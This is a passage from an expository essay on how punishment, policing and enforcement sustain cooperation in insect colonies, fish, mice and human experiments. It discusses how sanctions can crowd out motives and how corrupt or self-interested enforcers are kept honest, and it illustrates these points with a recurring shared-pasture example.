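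Killing seems to deter cheating more when it targets the cheats. Another stingless bee, *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, raises normal queens in large cells, but a larva in a small worker cell can become a dwarf queen. Dwarfs make up 86 percent of the queens raised but only 22 percent of those that head colonies, because workers kill most of them. Only 0.6 percent of larvae in worker cells become dwarf queens. Dwarf queens also lay fewer eggs, which is a further deterrent.

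### The case that cheats and punishers are both rare

All of this assumes that selfish members would do better if nobody stopped them. Christina Riehl and Megan Frederickson questioned this in a 2016 review, *Cheating and punishment in cooperative animal societies*, which covers social insects and vertebrates that raise their young together. They found that uncooperative individuals usually have lower fitness than cooperators, even when unpunished. Where cheating does increase fitness, it often stays rare because the benefit shrinks as cheating becomes more common. They concluded that both cheating and punishment are probably rarer than biologists tend to think, and that behavior that looks like punishment may not have evolved to limit cheating.

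Many peaceful groups may have no selfishness for policing to suppress. An idle member may be too young or weak to help, and others may attack it to compete for rank rather than to punish it.

Calling aggression "punishment" also requires strong evidence. Under Tim Clutton-Brock and Geoffrey Parker's definition, which *Punishment* (2019) sets out, the target must have lowered its partner's payoff by cheating, the punisher must bear a temporary loss, and the target must afterwards cooperate more with the punisher. Many reports of aggression toward lazy or selfish animals show only that the aggression took place.

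One reply is that punishment may be rare because it works. In *The role of threats in animal cooperation*, Cant (2010) notes that threats strongly influence people's behavior even though people rarely have to carry them out. He finds experimental evidence of similar hidden threats in some animals, but in others threats appear to be ineffective. On its own, this reply has the same weakness as Ågren and colleagues' point that effective enforcement is hard to see, because a lack of punishment could not be evidence against it. Experimenters can avoid this problem by making an animal break the rule and watching how the others respond.

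Experiments of this kind have given mixed results. In the African cichlid *Neolamprologus pulcher*, subordinates help a breeding pair and are allowed to stay in its territory. *Punishment controls helper defence against egg predators but not fish predators* reports that breeders attacked helpers more when researchers prevented the helpers from defending the territory against egg predators, but not when researchers prevented them from driving off predators of adult fish. Those predators also threaten the helpers, so helpers have their own reasons to drive them off and breeders don't need to force them. Naef and Taborsky (2020), in *Commodity-specific punishment for experimentally induced defection in cooperatively breeding fish*, varied two kinds of help independently, partly because earlier work couldn't distinguish punishment from the effects of disturbing the group. They also found that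 different kinds of help were regulated differently. Breeders also accept less help from helpers that are related to them, as García-Ruiz and Taborsky (2024) report in *Nepotism mediates enforced cooperation in asymmetric negotiations*.

A study of house mice supports the skeptics. Females nurse their young together, so each can leave the work to the other. In *No evidence for punishment in communally nursing female house mice* (2017), researchers made some females "lazy" by keeping them away for hours at a time. Their partners neither punished them nor nursed more to make up for it. The study suggests that punishment may evolve more easily where a dominant animal needn't fear retaliation, as in the cichlids, than among equals.

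The skeptical case is weakest for egg policing in honeybees. The evidence is against the proposal that this policing is a form of hygiene, in which workers eat each other's eggs because those eggs are defective and would die anyway. Workers leave dead eggs alone if the queen laid them, as Ratnieks and Wenseleers point out, and queenless colonies typically raise many workers' sons. Honeybee workers can therefore gain by laying eggs, and policing removes most of that gain. For helping in vertebrates, the skeptics have the stronger case so far, with a few exceptions such as the cichlids.

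### Observations that would separate the three effects

To find out what policing does in a particular group, researchers have to count selfish attempts and successes separately. In a beehive, workers attempt to reproduce by activating their ovaries or laying eggs, and they succeed when their sons reach adulthood. If policing reduces only successes, it is blocking selfish acts, but if it also reduces attempts, members have become less inclined to try, at least while the police are present. Researchers also have to look for new kinds of attempt, because bees that disguise their eggs or lay them in other colonies would otherwise seem to have stopped trying.

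If members attempt selfish acts less often, they may have lost the disposition to be selfish, or they may still have it and act on it only when doing so is likely to benefit them, as honeybee workers seem to do when their colony loses its queen. Observing the same members where they can't be policed would distinguish these explanations.

To tell whether policing redirects effort into cooperation, researchers need to measure each member's useful work, such as foraging trips or hours of digging, before and after policing begins. The group's total output is a poor substitute because it rises as soon as the damage stops. For example, a shared pasture might yield 1,000 liters of milk a day with ten cows per herder, but only 500 with fifteen. If guards bring the herds back to ten cows each and the yield returns to 1,000, they have only undone the overgrazing. If the yield rises to 1,050 with the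 same weather and the same cows, some herders have probably also started improving the pasture, perhaps by digging ditches.

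## Enforced and voluntary cooperation: what happens when enforcement weakens

Suppose the guards on the common leave one evening and don't return. Some herders keep grazing ten cows each, while others bring fifteen the next morning. Nobody could have told the two groups apart while the guards were there.

Cooperation is voluntary if a member would benefit from it or want it without sanctions, and enforced if it benefits the member only because something blocks or punishes defection. Ratnieks and Wenseleers make a similar distinction for insects, defining voluntary altruism as the amount of altruism that natural selection would favor without coercion.

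They also calculate that amount. A worker who stops working to lay eggs gains less when many others are already laying, and costs the colony more when few are left to work. In a large colony without policing, the two effects balance when the proportion of workers who lay is

(1 − R) / (1 + R)

where R is the relatedness among workers. For honeybees, with an R of 0.3, this is 54 percent. When a colony loses its queen and policing stops, about 40 percent of its workers lay, compared with at most 0.1 percent in a colony with a queen. So roughly 60 percent of workers refrain even when nobody makes them, and enforcement seems to account for nearly all the rest. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a queenless colony is dying and its workers have less to lose by neglecting it.

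### Lost ovaries, starved larvae and a guilty conscience

Removing the guards is a good way to test whether herders' cooperation is enforced, but the same test can mislead in other cases. Suppose that after many generations of policing, the workers of some species have lost their ovaries. If policing stops, they keep working because they can't lay eggs. To classify their cooperation, we have to ask whether a worker that still had ovaries would do better by laying eggs once policing stopped. If so, the cooperation is still enforced under the definition, even though it no longer needs policing.

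Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate that about 56 percent of female honeybee larvae would become queens if adult workers did not underfeed them. An underfed larva grows into an adult who can't head a colony, so helping may be her best option. Although she was forced to become a worker, she may then forage voluntarily. The University of Sussex, where Ratnieks has worked, describes worker insects as "to some degree oppressed" but not as slaves, since they gain by rearing their brothers and sisters.

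People can internalize a rule. A herder whose parents punished overgrazing may now be ashamed to bring an eleventh cow, even when there are no guards. This restraint is voluntary because the herder wants it, even though punishment produced it. Similarly, many animal cells destroy themselves when their DNA is damaged, which helps prevent cancer. Ågren and colleagues call this self-enforcement. But a mutation can disable the cell's response, and the herder's shame may fade after a few mornings of watching the neighbors bring fifteen cows.

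### Why coerced cooperation might not last

The argument that coerced cooperation is unstable has four premises.

1. A member whose cooperation is enforced would do better by defecting if it could avoid the sanction.
2. Members differ in how well they avoid it, and these differences spread through genes, imitation or learning.
3. Avoiding the sanction costs less than defection brings in.
4. Enforcers close loopholes more slowly than members find them.

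If all four premises hold, evasion spreads until enforcement no longer works. The first follows from the definition, at least for members who are still able to defect. The other three are empirical and may hold in some groups but not others.

Some bees disguise their eggs or kill the queen, which shows that ways of evading enforcement do evolve. Ågren and colleagues report that some lineages of honeybee workers lay eggs and escape policing, which can cause colonies to collapse, devastating apiaries. People also look for loopholes. In *When sanctions fail to increase cooperation in social dilemmas* (Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues, 2006), a sanction on one way of defecting could leave the group worse off if another way remained open, especially when people did not expect others to cooperate.

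A sudden lapse in policing may do more damage than slow evasion. Frank's concept of latent competitiveness gives an idea of how much more damage is possible. If competing doesn't reduce their vigor, ten strangers with a policing level of 0.99 have a latent competitiveness of about 10. If policing slipped to 0.9 before they could adjust, their output per head would fall from 0.90 to zero, whereas a group that had never had policing would still produce 0.1. But if competing slightly reduces each member's vigor (d = 0.1), latent competitiveness at a policing level of 0.99 is only 0.07. If all policing then vanished overnight, the group would keep about 93 percent of its output, at least until competitiveness evolved back up.

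### How the capacity to defect disappears

That second calculation is one version of the reply to the instability argument. If an unused capacity to defect is a burden, long enforcement can remove that capacity. A worker whose eggs never survive gains nothing from her ovaries and could use the energy elsewhere. Ågren and colleagues suggest that the physical difference between queens and workers can itself evolve as a form of enforcement. Once workers have become small and sterile, a mutation that only lets them evade policing does not help them.

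Sometimes an individual has nothing to gain by resisting coercion. In ants, bees and wasps, a female whose mother mated once shares on average 3/4 of her genes by descent with a sister and 1/4 with a brother. If she rears equal numbers of both, the average is 1/2, the same as for her own offspring. Ratnieks and Wenseleers point out that selection then does not favor resisting a mother who makes her stay and help, provided her work is as productive there as it would be in a nest of her own. They doubt that coercion started insect societies, though, partly because such societies would then be more common.

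Honeybees have policed for a very long time, yet their workers can still lay eggs, probably because colonies sometimes lose their queen and then raise one last batch of males from workers' eggs. A lineage whose workers had no ovaries would miss that opportunity. Some termites likewise keep the ability to molt into reproductive adults. When the king and queen die, many of them molt, although the colony needs only one of each sex and the extra ones are killed. Occasional gaps in enforcement may therefore preserve the ability to reproduce, which is also what makes those gaps dangerous.

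People rarely lose the ability to defect, so whether their cooperation lasts depends mostly on their motives. Enforcement might strengthen those motives by making cooperation a habit, but it might also weaken them.

### Motives that sanctions displace

In 1970, the social scientist Richard Titmuss argued that paying for blood "represses the expression of altruism". *Unintended Consequences of Cooperation Inducing and Maintaining Mechanisms in Public Goods Dilemmas* (Chen, Pillutla and Yao, 2009) recounts his comparison of blood donation in England and Wales, which relied on volunteers, with the American system, which paid many donors. The volunteers supplied better blood and met demand more efficiently. Titmuss based his conclusion partly on a decline in voluntary donors as commercial blood banks spread, a correlation that has other possible explanations.

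The usual economic approach to policy treats a fine or a payment as adding to the moral reasons people already have to behave well. But if incentives displace moral reasons, one can't simply add the two. A herder who keeps only ten cows out of decency may, once there is a fine for keeping an eleventh, start to treat the fine as the price of another cow.

Fehr and Rockenbach (2003), in *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*, tested this with students at the University of Bonn. The students played once, in anonymous pairs, and each started with ten money units. An investor could send any number of units to a trustee, and the experimenters tripled them. The investor also asked for an amount back, but the trustee could return any part of the tripled sum or nothing. In some pairs, the investor could announce beforehand that the trustee would lose four units for returning less than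 requested. A purely selfish trustee would return at most four units under this threat, and nothing without it.

| | No fine possible | Fine threatened | Fine available but waived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 24 | 30 | 15 |
| Investor sent | 6.5 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Trustee returned | 7.8 | 6.0 | 12.5 |
| Investor's final earnings | 11.3 | 9.2 | 13.8 |

Trustees returned the least to investors who threatened a fine and the most to investors who could have threatened one but didn't. With the amounts sent and requested held constant, the threat lowered returns by about 4.6 units.

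Investors chose whether to threaten a fine, so those who did may have put trustees off in other ways. Combining all 45 pairs in which a fine was available avoids this problem. Trustees in these pairs returned about 8.2 units on average, slightly more than where no fine was possible, though slightly less as a share of what they had received. The option to fine therefore did no clear harm overall. Threatening a fine seems to reduce returns, while conspicuously choosing not to threaten one seems to increase them.

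The size of the request also mattered. Returning two thirds of the tripled sum gave both players equal earnings. When investors asked for no more than that, threatening a fine reduced returns from 43 to 35 percent of the tripled sum, a difference that could be due to chance. When they asked for more, the threat reduced returns from 60 to 22 percent. Fehr and Rockenbach conclude that people react against sanctions that serve greed. They think this is why punishment works better in experiments where it falls on free-riders and benefits the whole group.

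In a further experiment, Fehr and Rockenbach showed 50 new investors how earlier trustees had responded, and 34 of the investors still chose to threaten a fine. They apparently wanted to punish cheats, even at a loss to themselves.

People also care whether the punisher profits. In experiments by Alam and Rai (2025), published as *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, one player either kept $20 or split it evenly with another, and a third player could then take some of the first player's money. In a one-round game, first players who knew that the punisher would get a bonus for punishing shared less often than those who faced no punisher. Unpaid punishers made no difference. In an eight-round version, Alam and Rai programmed the punishment to follow every selfish choice and no fair one. Sharing became more common, but players still shared less often when the punisher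 was paid than when the punisher was unpaid.

A rule that let punishers act only against players who kept everything did more to increase sharing, and the increase was largest where punishers were paid. Players no longer had to fear punishment for being fair, and the rule made clear which behavior the punishment was for. A sanction can therefore support a moral motive as well as displace it.

### Fines for late parents

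The best-known field experiment on fines took place in ten private daycare centers in Haifa in 1998. The centers closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the child. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) recorded late pickups for four weeks. Six randomly chosen centers then charged 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. They dropped the fine after 12 weeks, and the recording continued for another four weeks.

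In the six centers that introduced a fine, late pickups rose from an average of 8 a week per center before the fine to about 16 while it was in force, and to nearly 19 after it ended. In the four centers that never had a fine, they fell from 10 to about 8.

The popular explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, but the fine turned the teacher's time into a service with a price. Gneezy and Rustichini favor an explanation that doesn't require guilt. The contract gave the closing time but no penalty for lateness, so a parent who was often late might have feared something serious, such as losing the child's place. Once the centers announced a fine, parents could infer that 10 shekels was the worst that would happen. They tested this gradually, which fits the slow rise in lateness over the first few weeks, and they didn't forget it when the fine ended.

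Both explanations predict that lateness will stay high afterwards, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. Neither implies that fines always backfire. Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a very large fine would have stopped parents from coming late.

*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment in ten centers over 18 weeks, with records for each family. Lateness again rose under the fine, and this time it rose significantly further once the fine ended. The increase was larger in families that had often been late before.

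A survey failed to reproduce the effect. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the daycare situation to people recruited online and asked how late they would expect to be. Fines reduced the lateness people expected and did not change their moral view of it. This is weak evidence against the field result, because people imagining a daycare center may predict their own behavior badly. But the field result comes from one pair of researchers and a single small fine, so it seems unwise to base a general law of sanctions on it.

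### Taking punishment out of a public-goods game

Laboratory games make it easier to see what happens after enforcement ends. In a typical public-goods game, four players each receive some points and decide how many to put into a pool. The experimenter doubles the pool and divides it equally, so each point contributed returns half a point to the contributor and half a point to each of the others. The herders left their ditch undug because they faced the same equal split of output.

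Mizuno and Shimizu (2023) had 200 Japanese students play ten rounds with 20 points per round. For the first five rounds, half the groups played under a rule that took 12 points from anyone who contributed fewer than 10. Chen and colleagues ran two experiments, one with 160 students in Hong Kong and one with 128 in the United States, in which some groups faced punishments and others rewards. Their analysis combined the two kinds of group. The table gives average contributions as a percentage of what players could have given.

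| Experiment | With sanctions | After removal | Groups that never had sanctions, same later stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, first | 56% | 39% | 53% |
| Chen and colleagues, second | 60% | 31% | 30% |
| Mizuno and Shimizu | 71% | 38% | 29% |

Contributions fell sharply in all three experiments once sanctions ended. That alone doesn't show that sanctions did damage, because contributions usually fall over time anyway. In *Group leaders establish cooperative norms that persist in subsequent interactions*, for example, they declined across nine rounds before any punishment was possible. The last column is therefore the right comparison, and by that comparison only the first experiment shows lasting harm. That result is harder to interpret because its statistical test adjusts for contributions in the first stage, which sanctions may already have changed.

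Mizuno and Shimizu had preregistered a prediction that contributions would end up lower than in groups without punishment. Contributions ended up somewhat higher, but the difference could be due to chance. The data make serious harm unlikely but are consistent with a modest lasting benefit. In *Gossip Versus Punishment* (Wu, Balliet and Van Lange, 2016), an earlier chance to punish likewise had no effect on how much 265 players trusted one another or repaid trust in a later game. However, punishment had not raised contributions much in that experiment, so there was little added cooperation to lose.

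The evidence that sanctions weaken trust is a bit stronger. A player who sees others contribute under threat can't tell whether they would do so freely, and may assume they wouldn't. In *Undermining trust and cooperation* (Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues, 2006), people who had experienced a sanction trusted their fellow members less than people who had not, and the sanction reduced cooperation when trust had initially been high. Chen and colleagues also found less trust after sanctions, but their comparison pooled untreated groups with groups that had received a moral appeal, and the appeal groups had the highest trust.

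Distrust of this kind can make enforcement hard to give up. In *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system*, Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2005) found that people who already had a sanctioning system supported it strongly whatever they learned about how the group was doing, and that its presence made them more pessimistic about the group's prospects. They suggest that having a sanctioning system may itself create the need for one.

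Punishment can still be useful where trust is already high. Balliet and Van Lange combined 83 studies with 7,361 participants in 18 societies and found that punishment raised cooperation more in societies with high trust. This may be because people there see punishment as defending a norm they already share. The result concerns cooperation while punishment is available, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that trust may suffer afterwards.

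### When cooperation outlasts its enforcement

In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, some groups received an email about the importance of group work instead of a sanction. Their contributions rose from 53 to 63 percent and were still at 50 percent in the next stage, compared with about 30 percent in the other groups. With only eight groups per condition, the advantage over untreated groups fell just short of statistical significance. *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations* (Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, 2017) also found that a message that appealed to players' goodwill could keep cooperation high for many rounds without punishment.

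The effect of reputation also seems to persist after gossip is no longer possible. Wu and colleagues let some players send notes about others to their future partners. In a later game without gossip, these players entrusted more points to their partners than the other players did (7.9 on average, against 6.4) and returned 40 percent of what they received instead of 32 percent. Habit may be part of the reason. *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* describes an experiment by Peysakhovich and Rand in which people first played repeated games that either did or did not make cooperation worthwhile. Those who had played the games that made it worthwhile later gave more to a stranger, even though they could gain nothing by giving.

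People who are used to cooperating because it benefits them may thus continue for a while after the benefit ends. Five rounds of punishment apparently did not create the same habit, though punishment could do so. Players in Mizuno and Shimizu's game gave about 14 points when 10 were enough to avoid the penalty, so they had some evidence of one another's goodwill. Contributions still fell by almost half when the penalty ended. These experiments were all too short to imitate a childhood spent under a rule, so they provide little evidence about whether years of enforcement can produce a conscience.

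Once the guards are gone, the herders' restraint has a reasonable chance of surviving if the guards enforced a limit that everyone thought fair and herders could see their neighbors keeping to it when no guard was watching. The herders will probably overgraze the common if the guards took a cut of every fine, or if each herder believes that only the guards kept the others honest.

Restraint also lasts longer if defecting takes preparation. Once the guards leave, herders who kept their extra cows in a barn can overgraze the next morning, while those who sold them must first buy new ones. That delay gives the others time to call the guards back, which they may need because policing can be much harder to start than to keep going.

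## Enforcers with interests of their own

Guards who stay at the gate can still fail the herders by sleeping through the night, letting in a herder's extra cows for a share of the milk, or grazing extra cows of their own. The herders could hire an inspector to watch the guards, but the inspector might take a share of the milk too, so someone would have to watch the inspector.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, traces this regress to the Roman satirist Juvenal, who thought it useless to put wives under guard because nobody could trust the guards. In Plato's *Republic*, by contrast, Glaucon calls it absurd for a guardian to need a guard. Hurwicz warns that economic models can hide the problem. Economists sometimes call a rule self-enforcing if no player can gain by switching to another permitted move. But no rule permits bribes, so a model that considers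 only permitted moves can't show that the guards will stay honest.

### Leaving the policing to somebody else

An enforcer can fail by doing nothing. This second-order free-riding is especially hard to overcome in Frank's ostracism model, where policing brings no immediate benefit.

Members of a group interact in two periods. In the first, each acts selfishly with probability z and cooperatively with probability 1 − z, and each behaves the same way in the second. Everyone's payoff depends on how much of the group cooperates, but cooperators give up a fraction d of theirs. (In this model, d is the loss from cooperating, not from competing.) Cooperators can invest an amount a in expelling selfish members after the first period. This takes a fraction caz̄ of their first-period payoff, where c scales the loss and z̄ is the group's average selfishness. The loss grows with z̄ because it takes more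 work to expel more selfish members.

Each selfish member faces a probability A = (1 − z̄)ā of expulsion, where ā is the cooperators' average investment. The second-period payoff for those who remain is F = 1 − (1 − A)z̄, and K is the weight of the second period relative to the first. A member's fitness is

w = z[(1 − z̄) + K(1 − A)F] + (1 − z)(1 − d)[(1 − z̄)(1 − caz̄) + KF]

The part that begins with z is what the member gets from acting selfishly, and the part that begins with 1 − z is what it gets from cooperating. Without policing, selfishness settles at 1 − r/[d(1 + r)], where r is relatedness. Policing can then spread from zero when

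c < K(d − r) / (1 − d)

The table gives the results when both periods count equally (K = 1) and cooperating costs half of a member's payoff (d = 0.5).

| Group | Relatedness (r) | Selfishness without policing | Policing spreads if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten strangers | 0.1 | 82% | 0.8 |
| Three strangers | 1/3 | 50% | 0.33 |
| Two strangers | 0.5 | 33% | 0 |

Doubling K doubles these limits, because all the benefit of policing comes in the second period. Two strangers never start policing, even though each acts selfishly a third of the time. A policer sometimes acts selfishly too, so policing also raises its own risk of expulsion.

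Free-riding persists in this model because a cooperator who leaves the policing to others still does better than one who polices in the same group. Frank says only that the benefit to the group "partly overcomes" this difficulty. The advantage of low relatedness also depends on the assumption that the policer's loss shrinks with its first-period payoff, which El Mouden and colleagues questioned in Frank's other model. Without that assumption, the limits would be about 0.15 for ten strangers and 0.17 for three.

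### Why policing falls to the strong

Frank also asked who does the policing when some members are stronger than others. He used the earlier model, in which policing and competing leave a member with a vigor of 1 − ca − dz, where d again sets how much vigor competing uses up. He replaced the 1 with k, the member's initial resources, and let members adjust their policing to their own k.

Suppose half of the members start with 1.075 and the other half with 0.925, policing has a cost c of 0.1, and the group's average investment in policing is 0.75. The stronger half then invest 1.5 each and the weaker half invest nothing. A member can invest more than 1 because only the average has to stay below 1. The stronger members use up 0.15 on policing and have 0.925 left, the same as the weaker members. A 7.5 percent advantage over the average is therefore enough to double a member's policing.

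If the cost of policing were 0.5, the same advantage would raise a member's investment by only 0.15, so small differences in strength matter most when that cost is low. These results hold as long as the differences are small enough that no member's preferred investment would be negative. For larger differences, Frank expected that members below some cutoff in strength wouldn't police at all, but he hadn't proved it.

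He concludes that "the well endowed take over social control". In his model everyone still ends up with the same fitness, because the strong use up their advantage on policing. They also can't exempt themselves from the policing they carry out, though powerful enforcers outside the model often do.

### Guards who keep extra cows

Suppose two of the ten herders make themselves guards. They limit each of the other eight herders to ten cows but keep fifteen each themselves. If each extra cow lowers the yield by ten liters, as in the earlier examples, and guarding takes no effort, the milk divides as follows.

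| Herders with fifteen cows | Milk for each of them | Milk for each of the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 1,000 |
| Two guards | 123 | 82 | 900 |
| Seven guards | 72 | 48 | 650 |
| All ten, with no policing | 50 | – | 500 |

Two corrupt guards are worse for the other herders than two honest ones, but much better than none. They also have a reason to keep watch, because every cow they turn away leaves more grass for their own cows. With seven such guards, the remaining three herders would be better off without any policing.

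Omar Eldakar and David Sloan Wilson call this strategy the selfish punisher. Binghamton University's *Researchers explore altruism's unexpected ally — selfishness* explains that a selfish member has its own incentive to get rid of other selfish members. In a simulation in *Selfish Punishment* (Eldakar, Farrell and Wilson, 2007), altruism and punishment became negatively correlated, so the members who punished cheats tended to be cheats themselves. *Despotic aggression in pre-moulting painted buntings*, a study of a songbird, suggests that selfish individuals should be better able to bear the burden of punishing, since they already have an advantage over altruists.

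Francisco Úbeda and Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán studied similar enforcers in a model called the corruption game. Players choose whether to cooperate or defect, and whether to punish defectors. Punishers who defect can receive a smaller penalty than other defectors because their position lets them sidestep punishment, according to Reason's *Power and Corruption Good for Society?* The smaller penalty makes up for what they lose by punishing others. The population can settle into a mixture of corrupt punishers and cooperators who would defect if nobody punished them for it, and its total payoff is sometimes higher than it would be without corruption. Úbeda and Duéñez-Guzmán concluded that penalties should always be lower for punishers than for everyone else.

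Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin (2012), in *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World*, later found a better outcome when cooperators gave punishers a small reward, which could be as slight as a little extra social status. When nobody defects, honest punishers have nobody to punish but still receive the reward, so they do better than cooperators who never punish. A population of honest punishers is then stable if the penalties for both ordinary and corrupt defectors exceed the gain from defecting. It also has a higher total payoff than a corrupt population.

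In the simulations, populations that began with nearly everyone cooperating and nobody punishing ended in defection or corruption, never in honest punishment. Corrupt populations could become honest if punishment became harsher and applied more equally to punishers and everyone else. Corruption may therefore be a step toward honest enforcement, but it is stable, so a population can get stuck there. If punishers lost status instead of gaining it, honest punishment would not be stable.

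Both outcomes seem to occur in insects. In the wasp *Dolichovespula sylvestris*, the punishers appear to be mostly queens and workers who themselves cheat. When researchers put ants with developed ovaries into colonies of a Japanese *Diacamma* species, workers with inactive ovaries attacked them. Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin cite studies of human societies in which corruption is associated with more crime and less trust. This is evidence against the view that corruption helps, although distrust may also encourage corruption.

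### Paying the guards

The herders could pay their guards a wage instead of tolerating the guards' extra cows. In *Guards vs Vigilantes*, Breen and Tavoni compare two ways of running a commons. In one, users punish each other without pay, as in Maine's lobster fisheries. In the other, a tax pays for guards, as it did on mountain pastures in the Italian Alps.

Paying guards through a tax makes cooperation easier to maintain because the tax takes part of whatever an overgrazer gains. With a 20 percent tax, it takes a fifth less punishment to make overgrazing unprofitable. When everyone cooperates, guards and herders earn the same if the guards' share of the population equals the tax rate, so a 20 percent tax supports one guard for every four herders.

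But wages also make possible a new kind of failure, in which all the herders can overgraze while guards keep collecting the tax and imposing penalties too weak to change anyone's behavior. Unpaid enforcers could not survive in such a population, because they would do worse than herders who cooperated without punishing anyone. Breen and Tavoni assume that everyone pays the tax, which rules out free-riding by not paying it.

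*Structured populations facilitate cooperation in policed Public Goods Games* (Kaiping, Sluckin and Cox, 2015) suggests that this assumption matters. It found that mandatory payments to punishers support cooperation, though only weakly, and that optional payments work significantly worse. A herder who can refuse to pay has the same incentive to let the neighbors pay the guards as to let them do the policing.

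Kaiping and colleagues also found that punishers who benefit directly from punishing can spread in a population where most people defect. Letting guards keep the fines would give them such a benefit without a tax. But guards who live on fines earn more when herders break the rules and nothing when everyone obeys. In Alam and Rai's experiment, people also shared less when they knew the punisher would profit.

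### Guards who answer to the herders

Guards have a reason to do their job if they lose something when the herders stop cooperating. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2018) looked for the arrangement that supports the most cooperation when enforcers care only about their own payoffs. In their model, every producer's effort benefits the other producers and an enforcer, and the enforcer can spend effort to harm a producer who shirks.

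If the enforcer is effective enough, the best arrangement is for the enforcer to punish a shirker once, as harshly as possible, after which everyone goes back to cooperating. If the enforcer fails to punish, all the producers stop cooperating. If producers also withdrew cooperation when one of them shirked, shirking would be even less attractive, but the enforcer would have less reason to punish.

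Suppose cooperation brings the guard 10 liters of milk a day, starting tomorrow, and the guard values each day's milk at 90 percent of the previous day's. The future milk is worth 90 liters today, so the guard will put up to 90 liters' worth of effort into a punishment to avoid losing it. If the herders also stopped cooperating for ten days after every violation, the future milk would be worth only about 31 liters, and the guard would punish far less. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that communities should add their own sanctions, such as ostracism, only when enforcers are not effective enough.

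Large societies could extend this arrangement into a hierarchy, with senior enforcers watching junior ones and the community watching only those at the top. No one else needs to watch the community, because it is protecting its own cooperation. The community might not carry out its threat, though, because the herders would have to ruin their own pasture to punish one lazy guard, which gives them good reason to forgive the guard instead. The model also does not cover guards who use their weapons to rob the herders.

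Elections allow a less drastic threat. Hurwicz points out that voters can remove a supervisor who tolerates corrupt officers, which gives the next supervisor a selfish reason to behave better. Voters lose little by doing so, which makes the threat easier to believe, but they have to keep paying attention. IIASA (2019), a research institute in Austria, describes a model of bribery in which corruption falls as cooperation rises, then rises again as cooperation falls. These cycles sometimes die out and sometimes continue.

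Citizens can also keep some of the policing for themselves. In the model in *Corruption drives the emergence of civil society*, central punishment stops working once people can bribe the authorities. A weaker authority then does better than a stronger one, because it lets citizens restore cooperation by punishing each other. Herders who hand all policing to the guards would lose this safeguard.

### Guards who watch one another

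Hurwicz also imagines a circle of guards. The first watches the treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first watches the third. Three guards are enough if being watched keeps each guard honest. Hurwicz describes an agency where this failed because officials who took bribes gave a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage on to their own supervisors. Higher judicial officials eventually ended the scheme with a sting operation, which also advanced their careers.

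*Emergence of specialized third-party enforcement* (Mohlin, Rigos and Weidenholzer, 2023) models when enforcers have an incentive to keep one another honest. In the model, producers meet in pairs and can help each other at some loss to themselves. An enforcer then taxes both and may punish either. Afterwards, enforcers meet in pairs, and each may attack the other to seize the tax money.

Honest enforcers punish every producer who doesn't help, leave the rest alone, and attack only enforcers with a bad reputation. An enforcer who breaks any of these rules gets a bad reputation for several rounds. Corrupt enforcers collect taxes, never punish producers, and attack every enforcer they meet.

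In the main example, each producer makes 2 units alone and can spend 1 to give a partner 4. Taxes take 30 percent, the victim of an attack loses 5, and honest enforcers spend 0.3 a round on information. The payoffs below combine these numbers with a simplified version of the model, in which punishing takes no resources and nobody makes mistakes. The rows without enforcers are for comparison.

| Situation | Enforcers in the population | Payoff per person per round |
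|---|---|---|
| No enforcers, nobody cooperates | 0% | 2 |
| Corrupt enforcers, nobody cooperates | 9% | 1.4 |
| Honest enforcers, everyone cooperates | 28% | 3.5 |
| No enforcers, everyone cooperates | 0% | 5 |

Whether enforcers are honest or corrupt, they earn the same as producers, because people can switch between the two roles. Everyone gains from honest enforcers, although taxes and the loss of so many producers take up half of what cooperation adds. Corrupt enforcers leave everyone worse off than having no enforcers. A population can remain in either state for a long time.

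In this version, honest enforcement can spread once a small share of enforcers are honest. An honest enforcer gives up 0.3 a round to get information but avoids a loss of 5 whenever it meets another honest one. An honest enforcer therefore does better than a dishonest one once more than about 6 percent of enforcers (0.3 divided by 5) are honest. Honesty spreads most easily when fights between enforcers are very destructive and information takes little to get.

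However, enforcers can discipline one another without helping producers. Mohlin and colleagues also consider "parochial" enforcers, who attack only colleagues with a bad reputation and ignore what producers do. When reputation depends only on how enforcers treat one another, parochial enforcers take over and most producers defect. When they compete with honest enforcers who have their own reputation system, the honest enforcers win in the main example, but cooperation is slightly less common than defection when helping and enforcing require greater sacrifices. The enforcers' rules must therefore require them to protect producers as well as keep the peace among themselves.

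Mohlin and colleagues compare their honest enforcers to the Sicilian mafia, though "honest" means only that the enforcers keep to their code. A cattle breeder in Palermo told the sociologist Diego Gambetta that he and the butcher each expect the other to cheat, so both pay a percentage to a third man, Peppe, to make them keep their word. From the 1950s to the 1980s, a commission of mafia families regulated the use of violence, even against outsiders, but the families still fought wars in 1961–1963 and 1981–1985. The comparison fits the model, but two parties can gain from an enforcer whose services harm everyone else.

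### Experiments with enforcers

People seem willing to give power to enforcers who use it well. In *Building the Leviathan* (2016), Gross, Méder and colleagues let members of a group transfer their power to punish to one another. Punishment among equals failed to stop free-riding, but groups that could transfer power sustained cooperation. Cooperators who didn't punish gave their power to members who were willing to punish for the good of the group. These cooperators still free-rode on the punishers' effort, but their transfers made the punishers more effective.

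Giving an enforcer more power can also make corruption more attractive. Nautilus' *Why Anti-Corruption Strategies May Backfire* describes a public-goods game in which a leader could punish players and accept bribes from them. Bribery reduced contributions by 25 percent compared with the basic game. Leaders whose punishments did more damage were about twice as likely to accept bribes, which supports the case for limiting a central authority's power.

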